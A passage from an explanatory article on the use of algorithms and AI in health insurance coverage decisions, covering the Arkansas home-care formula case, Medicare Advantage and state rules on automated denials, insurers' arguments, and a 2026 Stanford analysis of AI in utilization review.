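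In Arkansas, a formula cut home care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain why. The litigation uncovered an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. In 2018, a state judge barred the agency from using the formula because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change.

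Both formulas were simple compared with deep learning, yet secrecy and a lack of training hid the errors for years. Dobbs could tell that 32 hours were too few, but she couldn't have found the coding mistake without lawyers and expert testimony. These cases are a good argument for letting outsiders examine a model, and they make the limits of the disclosure order against UnitedHealth look more serious.

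The Idaho and Arkansas cases are also an imperfect precedent for claims against private insurers, because they involved state governments. The right to due process generally restricts governments, not private companies, so a private insurer's customers usually have to rely on their contract or a specific law.

### Rules on AI in coverage review

Federal rules let Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms but require them to consider each patient's circumstances. Under a regulation that took effect for 2024 coverage, insurers deciding whether care is medically necessary must consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review any denial on medical grounds. In an example very close to Lokken's case, Medicare's February 2024 guidance allows an insurer to use software to predict how long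 a patient will stay in a facility, but not to end her coverage based on that prediction alone.

The government later proposed specific rules to prevent AI from discriminating among Medicare Advantage members, but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and has required a licensed professional to make that decision. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. The Texas rule is stricter as written but may be hard to apply, because it is unclear whether software has made part of the decision when it picks the cases a doctor looks at or sets the date of the review.

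State laws also don't protect many of the people who need them. Federal law can override state rules on Medicare Advantage, as Tunheim's ruling shows, and it generally prevents state insurance rules from applying to employers that pay directly for their workers' care. A Californian may therefore have strong protection under a plan she bought herself but lose it when she turns 65 and joins Medicare Advantage.

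Almost all of these rules depend on a human reviewer. Records of how often doctors reject the software's recommendation, and how long they spend on each denial, would show whether the reviewer affects the decision, as similar records would for the triage nurse who relies on a score.

### Insurers' arguments and the Stanford analysis

Insurers argue that somebody has to control spending, and that reviews protect patients from useless or risky treatment. In its memorandum, UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to contain costs, and quotes Medicare officials who called these reviews "an important means to coordinate care". Unnecessary care does harm patients, and premiums and taxes pay for it. This argument supports accurate reviews, but the reversal rates are a reason to doubt that insurers' reviews are accurate enough.

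Insurers have a better argument for automating approvals. If software approves a request in seconds, the patient gets care sooner and has nothing to contest. In June 2025 large insurers pledged to answer at least 80% of electronic requests in real time by 2027, as long as the requests are complete, and said that medical professionals would keep reviewing refusals on clinical grounds. It makes sense to automate approvals first, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, whereas a mistaken denial can keep a patient from recovering.

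*The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, published in January 2026 by Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford, weighs the benefits and risks of using AI in these reviews. AI could speed up a slow and expensive process and help hospitals send the right records the first time. But it brings automation bias and opacity into coverage decisions. Mello and colleagues conclude that neither insurers nor hospitals have governed these tools well enough. Their evidence comes partly from ethical reviews of tools at Stanford's own hospitals, so it covers hospitals' use of AI better than insurers' use.

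The arms race in their title refers to hospitals having AI too, including the appeal-drafting tools mentioned earlier, which make contesting a denial much cheaper. This could produce a flood of weak appeals that insurers answer with more software. More appeals could also help show how many of the denials that now go unappealed are wrong. Suppose patients and hospitals appeal 60 of every 120 nursing facility denials instead of 22. If insurers still reverse 95% of them, the denials people used to accept were probably wrong about as often as the ones they appealed. If the reversal rate falls to 50%, only about a quarter of the extra appeals succeeded, and most of the denials they contested were probably justified.
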